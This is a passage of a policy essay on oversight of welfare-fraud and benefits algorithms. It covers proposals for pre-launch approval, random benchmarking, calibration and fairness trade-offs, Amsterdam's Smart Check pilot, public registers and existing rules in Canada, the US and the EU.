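Green would make an agency justify its software in writing and win public approval before using it in high-stakes decisions. Lawmakers would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency would have to explain how far the decision depends on an official's discretion and show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it is accurate and fair in tests, outsiders can inspect its code and training data, and the agency can validly measure the outcome the algorithm predicts.

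Green would base the software's role on how much discretion a decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the software could decide largely alone. In the opposite case, people would decide without it. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the software improved their decisions.

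The agency would also need evidence that its human reviewers could do what it expected of them. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the tool. Ruth's agency could give its officials files with known answers, including those of honest hostel residents whom the model had flagged, and count how many residents they cleared. If the officials refused most of these residents, the agency could not present them as a safeguard. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring when officials overrode the model, including any racial differences.

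Elected representatives or the public would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure used for new regulations.

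Requiring an agency to get permission before it starts using an automated system gives the public more control than a right to sue does. But the people who grant permission may not be at risk themselves. A council under pressure to cut fraud could knowingly approve a system that delays payments to hostel residents, who may be few and seldom vote.

### A random share of cases without the tool

Engstrom and Ho propose "prospective benchmarking", in which officials decide a random share of cases without the software so that the agency can compare the results. The US Social Security Administration, for example, has software called Insight that flags possible mistakes in disability decisions. The agency could switch Insight off for a random set of cases and see whether the decisions got worse.

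Random selection matters because offices that volunteer for new software may differ from those that refuse it. To test a way of grouping similar cases, the same agency compared branches that had adopted it with branches that had not. Fewer errors in the branches that adopted it could have come from more motivated managers rather than from the grouping method.

Benchmarking can show how much time the software saves, where it makes mistakes, and whether officials who see its output simply repeat it. An agency that keeps benchmarking can also detect drift, in which a model gets worse because claimants or circumstances change. It could also hold a supplier to a performance standard without knowing how the supplier's secret model works. The random control cases in DWP's advances model serve a similar purpose.

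Suppose Ruth's agency sets aside a tenth of its monthly checks for randomly chosen requests. In a year, officials examine 1,200 such requests, including 60 from hostel residents. The model predicts that they will refuse 12 of the 60. If the officials insist on a tenancy agreement, they refuse 12, and the model appears to be right. If they also accept a letter from the hostel manager, they refuse one, and the agency discovers the fault. The comparison works only if these officials have a more reliable way to establish the facts than the officials whose decisions trained the model.

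Engstrom and Ho also acknowledge that officials who have grown used to a tool may look only for the mistakes it flags, even when it is switched off. They suggest including staff who did the job before the agency adopted the tool. Officials who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard on the comparison cases to make the software look bad, though the agency could learn from the extra errors they found.

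Congress, the president or the agency itself could require benchmarking. Engstrom and Ho doubt that many agencies would adopt it voluntarily, because agencies have more reason to advertise successes than to look for failures. Courts could also treat decisions made with untested software as arbitrary.

### Which faults each proposal would expose

Each proposal depends on somebody asking the right question about the fault.

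| Proposal | Biased training data | Wrong outcome variable | Badly chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a well-calibrated decision | Yes, if auditors check how officials made the records | Only if the standard covers the choice of outcome | Only if the standard limits false positives |
| Justification and public approval | Probably, if outsiders can inspect the data | Yes, because the agency must defend its measure | Yes, if the report gives the errors at different thresholds |
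| Random cases without the tool | Yes, unless the officials share the bias | Only if officials judge what the agency really cares about | Shows the errors on each side, but not the right balance |

The proposals would work better together. Requiring public approval would force an agency to defend its outcome variable before launch, and random cases would provide evidence about real use, which a report written in advance cannot. Huq's right would give people a way to enforce the standard if the agency ignored both.

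### Why calibration does not settle fairness

An auditor could find that a model was statistically well calibrated but treated honest people in different groups very differently. In a hypothetical example, 20 per cent of claims in group A and 10 per cent in group B are wrongful. The model catches 80 per cent of the wrongful claims in each group, and half of all the claims it flags are wrongful.

| | Group A | Group B |
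|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful claims flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Honest claims | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of honest claims flagged (false positive rate) | 20% | 8.9% |

A flag is equally predictive in both groups, since half of the people flagged in each have made a wrongful claim. Yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B.

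The general relation, where p is the share of claims that are wrongful, s the share of those that the model flags, and v the share of flags that are right, is

false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If the model catches the same share of wrongful claims (s) in two groups and the same share of its flags are correct (v), but the share of claims that are wrongful (p) differs, then the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags an honest person. To lower group A's false positive rate to 8.9 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of its wrongful claims, about 69 per cent of the model's flags in that group would have to be correct. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a member of group A than against a member of group B.

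An agency cannot determine by calculation which kind of equality to choose. If an investigation is frightening or delays money for food, equal risk of investigation for honest people seems most important. If officials treat a flag as evidence, it matters more that a flag means the same for everyone. The agency should also make sure that the 20 and 10 per cent figures are not the result of uneven checking.

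Calibration also depends on the outcome variable. A model can be perfectly calibrated for refusals even if hardly any of the people refused are dishonest, just as the hospital software was close to calibrated for cost but not for need.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI when it built Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), when the project began in 2019, caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to choose which applications to investigate, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It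 hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes that might stand in for ethnicity, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, it told the public that it had analysed the model for bias and would decide after a pilot whether the method was better for residents.

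The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city used fewer variables in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Under Green's proposal, the project would have needed approval from the public or an elected body.

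The training data, drawn from 3,400 past investigations, had familiar weaknesses. The city admitted that deciding whether a case had been worth investigating was partly subjective. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the cases in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they screened.

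Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications received from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
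| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the second. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants worth investigating, and this difference is why the measures disagree. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

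By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they, unlike the model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

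The city's data scientists tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared.

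Other gaps grew. The reliability of flags differed more between the two nationality groups, and the difference between full-time parents and other people widened. When the groups' true rates differ, it is mathematically impossible to make all the measures equal, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem slightly when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole and says that reducing one bias always increases another.

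From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every new application, this time with real consequences for applicants. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city investigated more people than before, but the share of investigations that found something barely changed. In late November, the city shelved the project.

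The extra investigations probably resulted from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were suspicious. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people in a population where few cases are suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. Applicants may have changed since the training data was collected, investigators may have labelled the cases differently, or three months may have produced too few cases in each group to distinguish a new bias from chance.

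During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could no longer compare the two as it had before launch. It could not tell whether caseworkers would also have flagged more women that summer. Having caseworkers screen a random share of applications would have helped the city find out.

The Participation Council was right to object, in that people went through needless investigations for a model that did not work. But Amsterdam looked for bias, found it and stopped within months, whereas Australia and Michigan kept accusing people for years. Other authorities did not check for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

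### Rules already in force

Canada issued one of the first national rules of this kind in 2019. Before a federal department automates all or part of a decision about someone, it must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels of potential harm. The department must publish the result and test for unintended bias before launch. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The rule combines front-end testing with the kind of oversight that Green criticises, because it does not require evidence that the human can catch the software's errors.

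By 2024 the Canadian government had published fewer than 20 assessments, while a register compiled by researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools, most of them federal. The public could therefore read assessments of only a small share of the government's tools. The difference does not show how many departments broke the rules, because many of the tools probably fell outside the directive, either because they were older or because they did not affect decisions about individuals.

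In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a companion memorandum on purchasing requires agencies to test what suppliers offer and to include monitoring in their contracts.

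The memoranda bind federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food benefits day to day. Ho and colleagues studied how state agencies use AI in benefits and found little rigorous evaluation. California requires departments to evaluate IT service contracts worth more than $500,000 after the work is done, but on the official form they only tick "yes" or "no" for whether the contractor finished on time, kept to the budget and met quality standards.

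The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. This duty, like the act's human oversight article, has been postponed to 2 December 2027. Some Dutch bodies already carry out such assessments. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a way for an organisation to reflect on its own system rather than a strict test for outside auditors.

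### Public registers

A register lets people find out that a system exists, which Ruth could not do from her refusal letter. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city's register, which listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. They asked eight people, including city staff, campaigners and ombudsmen, to use the register to work out how one benefits tool operated. The tool applies the legal eligibility rules, and a caseworker makes the decision.

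The entry covered the tool's data, legal basis and complaints procedure, and recorded that the city had done a rights assessment. The participants still identified dangers that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including a gradual decline in the tool's performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study had only eight participants, so it cannot show how often registers fall short. But Rotterdam's auditors reached a similar conclusion about their city's register, saying it was unclear whom it was supposed to inform.

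De Troya and colleagues also cite evidence that keeping a register disciplines an organisation, because staff have to list their systems and think about the risks. This effect depends on the register being complete and its entries being published promptly. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 federal agencies it examined. DWP published the record for its advances model in December 2025, after the model had been running for several years.

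The AI Act creates a public EU database of high-risk AI, but the public will not be able to see some of the most disputed systems. Those used for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the authorities can read, so a migrant scored by a tool like Britain's IPIC would not find it in the public section.

### Tests that agencies set for themselves

An agency that chooses its own test can influence the result, even unintentionally. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) demonstrated this by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She used eight reasonable sets of instructions and settings, and compared the model's labels with those of human coders.

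All eight versions had similar accuracy, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, but they gave different labels to almost a quarter of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions to which all eight gave the same label, the accuracy of her main version rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent without any change in its answers. The same rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of all answers, depending on the version. An agency could truthfully report the higher accuracy or the smaller workload.

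Sorting parliamentary questions is much less serious than deciding benefits, and fraud models usually work differently, but the official rules leave similar choices open. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they expect testing and oversight but let suppliers and public bodies decide much of what to measure and what result is good enough.

Outsiders could test these systems, and privacy law need not prevent it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports designed their own tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check. The city ran them on its records and returned only the totals, so the journalists never saw anyone's personal details. But they had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. A regulator with the power to inspect the records would not have to rely on the city's numbers.

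Somebody must also be able to act on a bad result. Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies probably already break the law when they adopt AI without evaluating it, because they cannot know how large a risk of error they are creating. A court could use that argument to enforce testing, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that judges generally hesitate to order agencies to conduct studies. A requirement to get permission before operating a system is easier to enforce, because the body that grants permission can refuse if it has not seen the evidence.

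### Problems that appear after launch

Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair before launch but unfair afterwards, so a certificate issued before launch would have been misleading. Ho and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, which may answer questions well in a laboratory but fail when real claimants ask about their own situations. They want agencies to spend less effort on paperwork before launch and more on continuous checks, starting with small pilots that have a safe fallback if the software fails.

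They also warn that heavy requirements could keep a bad human system in place. In Missouri, a federal court found that the state's understaffed food benefits service was violating due process. An agency that needs years of approvals to test a helpful tool may keep the old queues. A small pilot limits this problem, but its first participants bear the risk, as Amsterdam's applicants did. The agency should at least keep paying them while it checks their cases.

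### Whether the software improves on officials

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the basic test should be whether an automated system makes better decisions than people do. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he supports Huq's argument that a flaw in a machine does not by itself justify going back to humans, who are also biased and hard to understand. He says agencies should design their tools carefully, validate them and audit them repeatedly. If a tool then proves better than people, a right to a human decision could leave someone with a worse decision.

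Evidence supports taking the comparison seriously. Ho and colleagues report that nearly half of the refusals of American food benefits in 2023 were procedurally improper or came without adequate notice. Huq recalls that in 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, dropped a model that was good at finding defective water pipes. The people who made the decisions in its place found far fewer.

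Predictions about pipes are easy to check because workers can dig up a pipe and inspect it. Benefit agencies often have no such check, and if they treat officials' decisions as the correct answers, the software can never score better than the officials. A fair comparison needs evidence that comes from neither the officials nor the software, such as an independent investigation of randomly selected cases.

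Software can also reduce total errors while increasing them for one group. Suppose officials wrongly stop 1,000 honest people a year, 500 from each of two equally large groups. Software that wrongly stopped 150 people from one group and 650 from the other would make 200 fewer mistakes, but it would wrongly stop 30 per cent more people from the second group. Amsterdam faced a version of this choice because its model and its caseworkers burdened different people. Under Coglianese's test, a city would examine both before choosing, but the test does not determine whose burden to reduce.

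Green applies a similar test to officials and software together, asking whether officials decide better with the software than without it. This comparison is more useful if officials will stay involved, because a model that outperforms them on its own may still make their decisions worse if they override it in the wrong cases.

### People already harmed

Testing before use does not help people whom an existing system has already wrongly refused. After an audit, Ruth's agency might stop counting hostel addresses against new claimants, but the people it refused last year would still be unpaid. Most would not know they had a reason to appeal.

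An agency could plan for faults discovered later when it seeks approval. It could keep each person's score, the model version that produced it and the reason for the final decision, so that it can find everyone affected if an audit reveals a fault. It could also commit in advance to reopening those cases without waiting for people to apply, much as the British government is reassessing past Carer's Allowance decisions. None of the three proposals would require this, so people harmed by a fault would still depend on appeals, lawsuits or a government's willingness to pay.
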